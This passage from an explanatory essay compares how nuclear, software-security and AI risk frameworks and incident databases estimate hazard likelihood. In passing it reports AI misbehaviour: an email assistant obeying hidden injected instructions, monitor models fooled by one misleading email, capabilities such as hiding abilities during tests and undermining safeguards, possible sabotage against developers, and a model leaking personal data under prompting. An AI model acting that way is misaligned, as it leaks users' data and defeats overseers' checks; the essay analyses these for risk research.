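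They could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but they believed that the stated margins of error were much too narrow. Bartel adds that they criticised the treatment of earthquakes, fires and human error. The study also mostly left out sabotage because its authors had found no convincing way to estimate its likelihood, though they said that plants would be difficult to sabotage and that precautions should continue. A hazard can be left out of a calculation simply because nobody can estimate its likelihood, which is a particular danger with the deliberate misuse of AI.

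On 18 January 1979 the Commission withdrew its support for the summary and said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. Newspapers reported this as a rejection of the study, but the statement, which Chairman Hendrie (1979) sent to Congress, also supported wider use of the method. It allowed staff to use the estimates cautiously to compare designs or accident sequences, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision. It also told them to give special attention to several uses the reviewers had recommended, including setting priorities for reactor safety research.

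The Commission was thus willing to trust the ranking more than the total. This makes sense, because if every probability is five times too low, the total is wrong too but the order is unchanged. The order is less reliable if the errors affect some hazards more than others, as they would if analysts understood pump failures better than human error.

Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A relief valve had stuck open, causing a small leak of cooling water, and operators misled by their instruments shut down pumps they needed. The study had identified small leaks as a major danger. It had also concluded that most core melts would do little harm outside the plant, and this one did little. It had not identified this exact sequence of events, and the reactor's design differed from the two it had examined.

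The accident also gives a rough check on the total. Even if 100 reactors had run throughout the three and a half years since publication, a rate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year would have given less than a 2% chance of a core melt. At five times that rate, the top of the study's range for its probabilities, the chance would have been about 8%. One accident is weak evidence about a rate, but it fits the reviewers' view that the margins were too narrow.

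After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its contractors began studies of human error, fires and earthquakes, all gaps that the reviewers had found. The accident probably did as much as the probability estimates to prompt this work. *Categorization of Reactor Safety Issues From a Risk Perspective* (1985) ranked the Commission's open problems by risk. But a high ranking didn't guarantee quick action. The earlier study had also drawn attention to the danger of a plant losing all its alternating-current power, and the Commission did not issue a rule on that until 1988.

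### Software flaws and the chance of an attack

Security teams have a much longer hazard list than reactor engineers, and far more data on what happens to its entries. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives a public identification number to each known flaw in a software product. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's email assistant, is CVE-2025-32711. A CVE entry on its own describes a hazard without its likelihood. The list grows by tens of thousands of entries a year, and few companies can promptly fix every flaw that affects them.

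The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) adds a severity score from 0 to 10. An assessor records how an attacker could reach the flaw, how difficult the attack would be, and whether it would need a password or a mistake by the victim. The assessor also records how the attack would affect the secrecy, accuracy and availability of data. A formula turns these answers into the score, which was 9.3 for EchoLeak. The basic score reflects how easy an attack would be, but not how likely anyone is to attempt one.

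The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) adds that likelihood by giving each flaw a probability that somebody will be seen trying to exploit it in the next 30 days. A machine-learning model trained on records of past attacks calculates the scores from information such as whether attack code is publicly available. The developers publish new scores every day because attackers change their habits.

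Two common measures of how well a team chooses which flaws to fix are coverage and efficiency. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the team fixes, and efficiency is the share of the team's fixes that go to exploited flaws. A team that fixes every flaw has full coverage but very low efficiency.

In *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) found that a team would have to fix 58.1% of all flaws to reach 82.1% coverage if it chose them by severity score, but only 7.3% if it used EPSS.

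Suppose there are 10,000 flaws and attackers exploit 200 of them (an invented number). Both teams fix 164 of the 200.

| How the team chooses | Flaws fixed | Exploited flaws among them | Efficiency | Exploited flaws fixed if it chose the same number at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By severity | 5,810 | 164 | 2.8% | 116 |
| By EPSS | 730 | 164 | 22% | 15 |

In this comparison, choosing flaws by severity catches only about 1.4 times as many exploited flaws as choosing at random, while choosing by EPSS score catches about 11 times as many. This is the most direct evidence in the three histories that likelihoods can improve the use of a limited budget, because the researchers could check the scores against what attackers did.

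There are several reasons to be cautious about the eightfold saving. Jacobs and colleagues helped to develop EPSS, so they were testing their own system. They also held coverage fixed and measured the work needed to reach it, whereas most security teams have limited staff and must choose which flaws to fix. If a team can fix only 2% of its flaws this month, the two percentages don't show how much better EPSS would be at choosing them. The comparison also counts every fix as equal work, although one may take a minute and another may require shutting down a factory.

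EPSS is also limited because its records contain only detected attacks. If a spy agency quietly uses a flaw against three targets, the attacks may not appear in the records, and the flaw then counts as unexploited. The score leaves out severity, so a team that used EPSS alone could spend its time on frequent but harmless attacks and neglect a rarer one that would close a hospital.

Criticism has continued as more people rely on the scores. In *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, published by the standards agency NIST, Mell and Spring (2025) wrote that some EPSS values were known to be inaccurate. Partly to correct these errors, they proposed a further measure, the probability that somebody has already exploited a flaw. They also warned that official lists of exploited flaws may be incomplete. In *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) compared four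 scoring systems on 600 flaws in Microsoft products and found that they ranked the same flaws very differently. Severity and likelihood scores naturally disagree to some extent, but a team that relies on only one may not realise how much its priorities depend on that choice.

The length of the list has also become a problem for the people who maintain it. NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, whose analysts add severity scores and other details to CVE entries. In April 2026, NIST decided to stop analysing every entry. Somebody now has to set priorities both before the analysis, when less is known about each flaw, and after it. If the choice of what to analyse depends on existing evidence of attacks, the best-documented flaws will get even more attention, while a new kind of flaw could wait a long time for its first assessment.

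### How far these cases resemble AI

These fields had advantages that AI developers have for some hazards but not for others.

| Case | Known components | Operating data | Labelled outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle, early 1986 | Yes | 24 successful flights | Many part failures, no lost vehicle |
| Reactors, 1975 | Yes | About 200 reactor-years | Many part failures, no core melt |
| Software flaws, 2023 | Usually | Daily records of attacks | Yes, if somebody detects the attack |
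| AI email assistant that obeys hidden instructions | Partly | Extensive, but held by the company | Often |
| Catastrophic loss of control of an AI system | Partly | None for the whole event | None |

Rasmussen's team had records for pumps and valves, so they could estimate the likelihood of an accident that had never happened. An AI system also has ordinary parts, such as access controls and alarms, whose failures a company can count. Engineers can list the billions of numerical parameters in the model at its centre, but they can't look up a failure rate for any of them. They also have few rules like "no power, no pumps" for discarding impossible sequences, so they may have to keep many more on the list.

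Common-cause failures are likely to be a problem for AI too. A company might use one model to check another's work and multiply their error rates to estimate how often both will fail. If the two models had similar training, the same misleading email could fool both, and the estimate would be too low, as the early reactor estimates were.

AI companies have far more operating data than NASA had in 1986, because their systems handle enormous numbers of conversations and tasks. Engineers can use a valve's failure record for as long as they install the same valve, but AI companies replace their models often, and a record of one model's mistakes may be a poor guide to its successor. Estimates for AI would therefore need frequent updating, as EPSS scores do.

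The availability of labelled outcomes varies most from one AI hazard to another. Prompt injection is close to the software case. EchoLeak already has a CVE number, and a company can often establish afterwards whether confidential data left its network. Discrimination by a hiring system is harder to label, because somebody has to investigate who was qualified and why the system rejected them. Catastrophic loss of control has no outcomes to label, so analysts are in roughly the position of the reactor engineers of 1972, but without failure records for the most important component.

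## How AI risk frameworks handle likelihood

In 1987 a committee had to ask NASA to rank its critical items by probability, but AI companies already have instructions to estimate likelihoods in several documents, one of which is a law. If companies followed them all and published the results, a research funder could add many of the likelihoods missing from hazard lists. The usefulness of the estimates would depend on who makes them, on what scale, and on what companies are allowed to do when they can't make one.

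### What NIST asks organisations to do

The main American guide is NIST's voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. It divides risk management into four functions: assigning responsibilities ("govern"), identifying what could go wrong in a particular setting ("map"), testing for it ("measure"), and dealing with it ("manage").

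Likelihood matters most at two points. Under Map 5.1, the organisation documents the likelihood and magnitude of every impact it has identified, good or bad. It can base these estimates on expected use, experience with similar systems, public incident reports, feedback from outsiders or other data. Under Manage 1.2, it decides which risks to treat first based on impact, likelihood, and the resources or methods available. Considering available resources and methods is a rough way to account for tractability, so this rule is closer to what a funder needs than probability times severity is.

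NIST doesn't give a likelihood for any hazard, or a procedure for estimating one. *Map*, part of a playbook that accompanies NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, leaves the choice of scale to the organisation. The organisation could use red, amber and green, run simulations or use econometric methods, as long as it applies the same scale to all its AI systems.

Suppose two companies use the same email assistant, and both estimate a 5% chance that it will leak confidential data in a given year. One rates this risk amber and the other rates it red. Each company can still rank its own systems, but a funder who saw only the colours would think the second company had a bigger problem.

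An older NIST guide to information security, SP 800-30, has a common scale for likelihood. Its five levels for errors and accidents run from more than 100 times a year to less than once in ten years. AI companies could use this scale, but it would give an event expected once in 20 years the same rating as one expected once in a million years. That might be acceptable to an IT department sorting hundreds of small faults, but a funder comparing rare catastrophes would learn almost nothing from the ratings.

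There is a good reason for a general framework not to supply likelihood values. NIST wrote this one for organisations of every size and sector, and the likelihood of harm depends on how people use a system. A chatbot that invents facts is much more likely to hurt somebody in a clinic than in a video game, so a single national figure would be wrong for both. NIST handles such differences with "profiles", which are versions of the framework for one setting, such as hiring. A hiring profile could include typical error rates that apply only to hiring.

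### When nobody can make an estimate

NIST acknowledges that AI risks are hard to measure. Laboratory results may not match what happens in real use, a supplier may not disclose how it assessed its model, and specialists don't agree on which metrics are reliable. NIST also warns that being unable to measure a risk doesn't make it either high or low, so an empty likelihood column in a hazard list isn't evidence of either.

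Under Measure 1.1 of the NIST framework, an organisation records which risks it will not or cannot measure, and under Measure 3.2 it considers other ways to track them. The NIST playbook adds that if mapping a risk is prohibitively difficult, the organisation may consider a "no-go" decision, meaning that it doesn't build or launch the system. A company could therefore say that it had followed NIST whether it launched a product with documented gaps in its risk estimates or made a no-go decision.

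Companies' records of the risks they could not measure might be valuable to a research funder. If 40 companies had all tried and failed to estimate the same hazard, a study of how to measure it would be an obvious candidate for a grant. NIST asks organisations to document these gaps but does not ask them to publish the records.

NIST tells organisations to begin measuring with the most significant risks, so they have to decide which those are before they have measured anything. They must rely on the mapping stage's estimate, which may be a guess. If that guess is much too low, the hazard gets low priority and nobody collects the evidence that would correct the estimate. The funder in the five-hazard model who put A's probability at zero had an extreme form of this problem.

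NIST's guidance offers some protection against this. The playbook suggests that a team independent of the system's developers should assess likelihood and magnitude, and NIST wants organisations to repeat the assessment as the system and its uses change. Repeating it helps only if someone re-examines the neglected entries.

Some of NIST's advice on priorities requires no estimate of likelihood. NIST suggests giving higher initial priority to systems that affect people directly or were trained on sensitive personal data. It also says that development and deployment should stop safely where severe harms are occurring or "catastrophic risks are present", but it doesn't say how probable a catastrophe has to be. One company might stop at a one in 10,000 chance and another might continue at one in 100 without either clearly breaking the rule.

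### Twelve risks in alphabetical order

In July 2024 NIST published a profile for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. It covers twelve risks:

- information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- confabulation, or invented facts
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias
- human-AI configuration, which includes relying on a system too much
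- information integrity, which includes misinformation
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene or degrading content
- the value chain, meaning faults in components from other suppliers

The risks are listed alphabetically by official name, so a risk's position on the list doesn't indicate its importance. For example, weapons come first because their official name starts with "CBRN".

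The profile keeps the main framework's definition of risk, and in it NIST acknowledges that some risks are more likely to materialise than others. But it doesn't rate the likelihood of the twelve risks it lists. Ordinary users often come across invented facts, whereas a successful attack with a weapon that AI helped to build would be rare but have far worse consequences. A reader who wanted to compare these two risks would have to find both likelihoods elsewhere.

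NIST concentrated its list on risks that already had some empirical evidence and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. Like IARC's cancer groups, this approach distinguishes hazards by how well supported they are, without showing how common they are. A future hazard's absence from the list therefore doesn't mean that NIST judged it improbable.

The framework is now being revised for reasons unrelated to likelihood. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, and NIST (2026) listed this among its tasks in a March presentation. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page carries a notice of the revision, but no new version had appeared by early December 2026. If NIST made the same changes to the generative AI profile, the entries on information integrity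 and environmental impacts could shrink or disappear without anyone having re-estimated those risks. Readers of the shorter list would probably pay less attention to the removed risks, since people made little allowance for the missing branches of the car fault tree.

Another NIST project could lead to more numerical estimates of risk. In October 2026, NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announced a draft guide to technology risk across a whole organisation. The guide aims to get organisations to quantify risks in financial and other terms, so that executives can compare them with the rest of the business. It covers "super intelligence" alongside cybersecurity and privacy, and NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page updated in September 2026, now includes the AI framework under that heading. These estimates would help an executive divide a company's budget,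 but they would be less helpful to a funder concerned with harm to the public, because a company may lose little money from harm to other people.

### The European Union's list of uses

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but its main categories are lists of uses. Irigoyen and colleagues describe four levels. Social scoring and some kinds of manipulation are unacceptable and therefore illegal. Uses such as hiring, credit, biometric identification and running critical infrastructure are high-risk and carry the heaviest duties. Chatbot providers mostly have to make sure people are told they are talking to a machine, and few or no obligations apply to spam filters.

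A tool that sorts job applications therefore counts as high-risk no matter how rarely it makes mistakes. Legislators judged the whole class of systems at once without assigning a probability, much as the Atomic Energy Commission classed reactor accidents as either credible or not credible.

An advantage of this is that a company can't escape its duties by writing down an optimistic likelihood, as NASA's engineers could when they justified keeping the O-ring joint. But the list doesn't show whether hiring tools harm more people than credit scoring does, so it doesn't help a funder choose between them.

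Once an AI system is classified as high-risk, Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires its provider to identify the system's risks, then estimate and evaluate those that could arise from intended use or reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider must also evaluate other risks discovered later. It makes the estimates itself, and the Act doesn't set a numerical scale for them.

Canada's government has imposed a common scale. Irigoyen and colleagues report that since 2019, federal projects that automate decisions about people have had to complete a questionnaire with 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation. The resulting score puts the system on one of four levels. A Level I system needs basic documentation, while a Level IV system, such as one for parole decisions, needs outside review and a way for a person to override the system. The results are public, so anyone can compare projects.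 But the questions cover matters such as design, data sources, privacy and bias. The score does not measure how often a system fails, so two systems on the same level could have very different failure rates.

### The EU code for general-purpose AI

The EU has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind the leading chatbots. Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories must assess four risks, regardless of how likely they consider each one: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

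Signatories to the code must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each risk. According to Ziosi and colleagues, signatories can express these estimates in words or numbers, using formats such as scores, matrices and probability distributions.

| Format | Example in the code | What a funder could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Score in words | "Moderate" or "critical" | Rank risks, if every company uses the words in the same way |
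| Matrix in words | Probability "unlikely", impact "high" | Separate likelihood from severity, but not calculate an expected loss |
| Matrix in numbers | A range of percentages and a range of damage in euros | Calculate a range for the expected loss |

An estimate in the last format might be a 1–3% chance of €2–10 billion in damage (the figures are invented). The expected loss is then between €20 million and €300 million. That range is wide, but a funder could still see that the risk is far larger than one with an expected loss of €1 million. The estimate also needs a time period, because a 3% chance over one year is a much greater danger than a 3% chance over the ten years that a model might be in use.

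A company that can't estimate a risk in numbers must still estimate it in words. The code also requires a safety margin to allow for errors in the assessment, improvements in the model after testing, and people getting around safeguards. This is a sensible response to uncertain estimates, and a funder could follow it by giving extra weight to the hazards whose likelihood is most uncertain.

Signatories must also involve independent outside assessors under some conditions, but independence is hard to guarantee. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and could sometimes block publication of bad results. An assessor in that position might hesitate to change a risk's rating from "unlikely" to "likely".

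### International standards

The international standards body ISO has more general guidance. ISO 31000, which any organisation can use, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including good effects. ISO/IEC 23894, from 2023, adapts the ISO 31000 process to AI. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which is for safety work, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm.

The choice between these definitions can change a ranking even when the likelihoods stay the same. For example, a fault might cost a company €50,000 and its customers €5 million. A company that assessed the fault only against its own financial objectives might put it near the bottom of its list. Under Guide 51, which is about harm to people, the same fault could be near the top if it threatened customers' safety.

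Among the standards, IEC 31010, a catalogue of assessment techniques, comes closest to providing a method for estimating likelihood. It includes fault trees, event trees, FMEA and structured expert consultation, and it allows results in words, ranks or numbers. According to Ziosi and colleagues, it also calls for independent review and for comparing predicted outcomes with actual ones. This comparison would be particularly valuable for AI because it would show whether events that a company calls "unlikely" in fact happen often.

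Ziosi and colleagues point out that the AI standards mostly address narrow-purpose systems and largely predate general-purpose AI. An analyst can draw a reasonably complete event tree for software that reads X-rays. But people may use a chatbot for tax returns, medical questions and computer code, and its maker can't list every use in advance, let alone give each one a likelihood.

Ziosi and colleagues also contrast AI with aviation, where the American regulator, not the manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. For a failure that would destroy a large airliner, the usual target is less than about one per billion flight hours. This is a target rather than an estimate, and estimates can be badly wrong, as they were for the aircraft batteries that Leveson described. But manufacturers all use the same unit, so people can compare their estimates with each other and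 with the accident record, whereas AI companies have no equivalent shared unit.

### How AI companies choose which risks to track

The leading AI companies also publish safety frameworks, which affect research more directly because company staff work from them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has five tests for deciding which dangerous capabilities to track. OpenAI must be able to measure the capability and identify a plausible route from it to harm. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI takes to mean thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be harm that people could not already cause without advanced AI, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

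The five criteria do not include probability. Plausibility is a yes-or-no test, so routes to harm with a 1-in-50 chance and a 1-in-50,000 chance can both pass. The requirement that harm be immediate or irreversible also makes it easy to exclude slow damage, such as a gradual loss of trust in the news, however likely it is.

The measurability test could distort priorities more. A company might track a hazard because it has a good test for it, while ignoring a worse one that it lacks a test for. OpenAI reduced this danger by creating a second group, called research categories, for capabilities that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria. In 2025 these included hiding abilities during tests and undermining safeguards. OpenAI committed to further work on threat models and tests for this group, which the value-of-information argument would support if those hazards might turn out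 to be large.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind organised their 2025 frameworks around capability thresholds. A model reached one of Anthropic's thresholds if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical education to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Google DeepMind looked for the lowest level of capability at which a model could play a part in severe harm. When a model reaches a threshold, the company must add safeguards or take other action.

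A capability threshold describes what a model can do, but likelihood also depends on what people do with the model. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 people a year try to make a weapon covered by the threshold, and that a model raises each person's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%. The expected number of successes rises from 0.02 to 0.2 a year. If only two people try, it rises from 0.002 to 0.02. The model has crossed the same threshold in both cases, but the added risk is ten times as great when 20 people try.

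Companies can reasonably defend basing thresholds on a model's abilities rather than on the likelihood of attacks. They can test abilities before release, but they can't count attacks that nobody has yet attempted, and if they waited for data on how often attacks happen, they couldn't act until a disaster had happened. Thresholds screen for severity first and help a company decide when to act. They are less useful for deciding whether to hire a biologist or a security specialist next.

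Ziosi and colleagues criticize how companies apply thresholds. Some companies stop release or development when a threshold is crossed, while others use a series of thresholds that each add more safeguards. Companies often leave out the safety margin that the EU code requires. They also tend to judge each risk separately, without saying how they would decide whether several moderate risks add up to an unacceptable one. Outsiders therefore can't use the thresholds to compare risks across companies.

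Published risk reports do contain some language about likelihood. In October 2025 Anthropic released a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work or otherwise act against its developers' wishes. Anthropic judged the risk of such actions contributing significantly to a later catastrophe "very low, but not completely negligible". Its detailed reasons are more useful than a number alone would have been, but "very low" is as vague as the "very unlikely" in NASA's ranking method.

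Some researchers want companies to go further and write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release. Ziosi and colleagues describe proposals for a safety case to show that the probability of catastrophe during a model's deployment is below an agreed limit. To show this, a company would have to commit to a probability, or at least an upper bound. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that no safety case can rule out unknown hazards and that a tidy argument could create false confidence.

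### Taxonomies that stop at the catalogue

Many compilers never meant their lists to include likelihoods. For example, Slattery and colleagues openly decline to rank the entries in the MIT repository. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) write in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* that of at least 74 AI risk taxonomies, "almost all stop at the catalog". They mainly object to the lack of tests rather than the lack of likelihoods, and they work for a firm that audits AI systems, so they have a commercial interest in saying that a catalogue isn't enough.

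Their own taxonomy has 70 active subcategories, and they grade one of them, the leaking of personal data, using published results for a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Testers gave the model email addresses and then tried to get it to reveal them. It revealed none when they simply asked, 51% after seeing one example of a model disclosing such data, and 84% after seeing three. A table converts these rates into severities of 1, 4 and 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. The worst result determines the grade, which is E, the lowest.

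Galdon Clavell and colleagues use "severity" here for what is largely a likelihood. The 84% is the probability of a leak once somebody has supplied three examples, and it doesn't measure how much the leak would hurt anyone. Estimating the rate in real use would also require knowing how often people supply such examples. If they did so in one conversation in 10,000 and the model otherwise leaked nothing, it would leak in about 84 conversations per million. If they did so in one conversation in 100, it would leak in about 8,400 per million, but the grade would still be E.

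They grade by the worst result because, they argue, an average would hide how quickly the model stopped being cautious under light pressure. That is right for an auditor who has to decide whether a safeguard works. An average over the three tests would not be a real-world rate either, because it would depend on how many tests of each kind the auditor ran.

They list each way that a risk can arise and leave a visible blank wherever they have no test, a practice that would improve almost any hazard list. In their example, they have tests for a model that repeats data from a conversation or from its training, but none for data that passes from one customer to another. Readers can see that nobody has measured the third problem and won't mistake the blank for a low score.

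But they keep most of their other scales private, so a funder can't check whether a D for bias represents as much harm as a D for privacy.

The table below compares how close each document comes to providing a usable likelihood. "Sets a scale" means two organisations with the same evidence should reach the same rating.

| Framework | Names likelihood | Requires an estimate | Sets a scale | Supplies values |
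|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Yes | Yes, but voluntary | No | No |
| NIST generative AI profile | Yes | Through the main framework | No | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Yes, by law | No | No |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | Yes | Yes, for signatories | No, a choice of formats | No |
| ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 | Yes | As guidance | No | No |
| OpenAI framework, April 2025 | As plausibility | No | No | No |
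| Anthropic and Google DeepMind frameworks, 2025 | Mostly as capability | No | No | No, though an Anthropic risk report uses words |
| Eticas taxonomy | As a failure rate in tests | Yes, where a test exists | Yes, mostly private | One worked example |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | No | No | No | No |

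## What incident databases can and cannot count

None of these frameworks supplies likelihoods that a funder could use, so the next place to look is the record of past harm. Public databases now list thousands of AI incidents, and researchers have used one of them to argue that experts overlook some common harms. The incidents are mostly real, but the number in each category depends on the choices of journalists and editors as well as on how often the harm occurs.

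### How a case gets into a database

The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit reports, nearly all of them news stories. Editors review the submissions and group reports of the same event under one incident number. By mid-November 2026, these numbers had reached at least 1828, which gives a rough idea of how many incidents the database contains.

The OECD uses software instead. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one labels each remaining event as an incident if AI led to harm, or as a hazard if AI could plausibly lead to harm. The models then label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label.

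In the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a "hazard" is a news event rather than an entry on a list of things that could go wrong, and the OECD's models apply the term broadly. In November 2026 the hazards included Microsoft's lobbying against a proposed American ban on Chinese data-centre parts and a German official's forecast that AI could lead to the loss of 800,000 jobs over 15 years. The software also stops adding articles to an event after four days. The OECD warns that the software would probably treat later articles as a separate event, so a story that stays in the news could be counted more than once.

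AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is another collection of cases from the media. Golpayegani and colleagues report that its entries have labels for the sector, the technology, its purpose and its effects.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its cases from the AI Incident Database. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, a language model sorts these incidents into the MIT repository's categories and rates their severity. The tracker's totals are therefore not evidence independent of the database.

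| Collection | Size in 2026 | Where the cases come from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Incident numbers up to at least 1828 | Submitted reports, mostly news, which editors review |
| OECD monitor | About 18,935 incidents and hazards | News articles that software selects |
| AIAAIC | More than 2,200 incidents | Media coverage |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | 1,600 incidents | The AI Incident Database |

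The OECD counts about ten times as many cases as the AI Incident Database. Both are supposed to cover the whole world, so most of the difference must come from how they find and count cases.

The tracker's severity ratings are hard to check because experts disagree about severity too. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models agreed with the reviewers' final joint ratings at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other, but the reviewers' low agreement makes this a weak test.

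### What developers, researchers and the news describe

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks developers write about, the risks researchers write about, and the incidents that reach the news.

For developers, the study used model cards from Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Each card describes a model and its limitations. Of 461,181 cards in July 2024, only 64,116 had a section on risks, and most of those contained just the blank template. OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted 37,401 mentions of risks, including repeats, from the other 9,668 cards. For researchers, the study used the 967 entries then in the MIT repository, and for incidents, it used the 869 in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025.

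Rao and colleagues sorted every item into the repository's seven domains. Human reviewers had already labelled the repository's entries. GPT-4o labelled each of the other items three times, and the researchers kept any label that came up at least twice.

| Domain | Developers' mentions | Researchers' entries | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
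| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Discrimination and toxicity, plus AI system failures | 81% | About 40% | 51% |

(The 40% is what the other figures in that column leave over.)

Some differences are larger within a domain. Attacks on AI systems, such as prompt injection, made up 6% of researchers' entries but 1% of incidents. Leaks of private information also made up 6% of researchers' entries, and 7% of incidents. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15% of incidents.

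Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both overlook malicious use and misinformation, and they want researchers to give these more attention. They defend how much researchers write about socioeconomic harm, calling it "forward-looking" because such harms take longer to appear and are less likely to make the news.

The study treats a shortage of entries as neglect and a surplus as foresight. Both readings could be right, but the incident shares can't establish either, because they look the same whether researchers are ahead of events or mistaken about them. The study also compares descriptions of risks rather than the research itself, and an author can list one hazard in a single line but spend ten years studying another.

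### How easily the gaps could disappear

The gap between researchers and incidents on malicious use is only five percentage points, and part of it may come from the labelling. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the repository's entries, it agreed with the human labels 83% of the time, but it put 32 entries, about 3% of the repository, under malicious use when the human reviewers had put them elsewhere. Rao and colleagues thought many of these choices were defensible, since the categories overlap. Their comparison uses human labels for the repository and GPT-4o's labels for the incidents, so if GPT-4o applies the malicious-use label more readily than people do, only the incident share goes up. They checked GPT-4o's accuracy on model cards and on the repository, but report no check for incidents.

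Uneven reporting could easily account for the rest. If a case of malicious use is 1.4 times as likely to get into the database as any other case, then malicious use makes up 17% of the underlying cases, the same as its share of researchers' entries. The true ratio is unknown and could be below 1, since many scam victims never tell anyone. If so, researchers' entries underrepresent malicious use by more than a comparison with the database indicates.

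The gap with developers is harder to explain by overrepresentation in the database. Malicious use would have to be almost seven times as likely as other cases to be included for its true share to be as low as the developers' 4%. However, someone writing a model card for a speech-recognition model is describing how the model fails and may not know who will use it, so the gap is a good reason to improve model cards but a weaker reason to move research money.

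The same calculation works in the other direction. The share of researchers' entries that concern socioeconomic harm would match that harm's share of real cases if such cases were about a fifth as likely as others to be recorded. For attacks on AI systems, the figure is about a sixth. Differences of that size are quite possible, given how these databases work.

### From harm to headline

Before a case can enter the AI Incident Database, somebody has to notice the harm and connect it with AI, a journalist usually has to write about it, and somebody has to submit the article. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the media favour surprising or controversial events, and that only a very small fraction of the incidents they cover reach the database, almost all of them from reports in English.

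Totals also depend on where editors look. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 148 entries that the database added between May and July 2026. At least 15 are about Kosovo, a country of under two million people, including 14 of the 25 entries on political influence. Atherton, one of the database's editors, had come across AI-generated videos about Kosovo's election and decided to look through earlier local coverage. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs, and points out that the search preserved cases the international press had missed. The search was worthwhile, but it would make Kosovo stand out misleadingly in a chart of political manipulation by country.

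Readers don't always notice such warnings. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a post on the database's blog that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a *Guardian* headline attributed the finding to a "study".

Reporting delays also distort recent figures. Abraham and colleagues found that driverless car incidents were reported an average of 170 days after they happened. The last few months in a chart will therefore tend to look safer than they were.

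*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that the number of reported incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, though Atherton told Booth that this partly reflects closer media scrutiny. Reports of malicious use have grown eightfold since 2022, while reports of misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. Because the mix of incidents changes, Rao and colleagues would have found different gaps if they had made their comparison in a different year, even with the same list of researchers' concerns.

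The OECD tries to correct for media attention by dividing the number of incidents by the number of all AI events in the news. The OECD (2026) told a conference in January that this proportion was stable, and later reported on its website that it had fallen. The proportion is better than a raw count, but news coverage doesn't measure people's exposure to AI. If newspapers doubled their coverage of AI companies' share prices, the proportion would fall even if no one were safer.

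### Slow harms and new ones

Some harms are unlikely to enter an incident database, however many people they affect. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC both define an incident as a single event, which for AIAAIC must also be "sudden". A gradual loss of critical thinking does not happen on a particular date or make the news. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, makes the same point about emotional dependence on chatbots and subtle persuasion. It adds that none of the cases includes a child's own account.

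This supports Rao and colleagues' defence of the researchers. The 4% figure for socioeconomic harm is probably too low, for reasons unrelated to how much of it occurs. But nobody can say by how much, so it doesn't follow that 18% is right.

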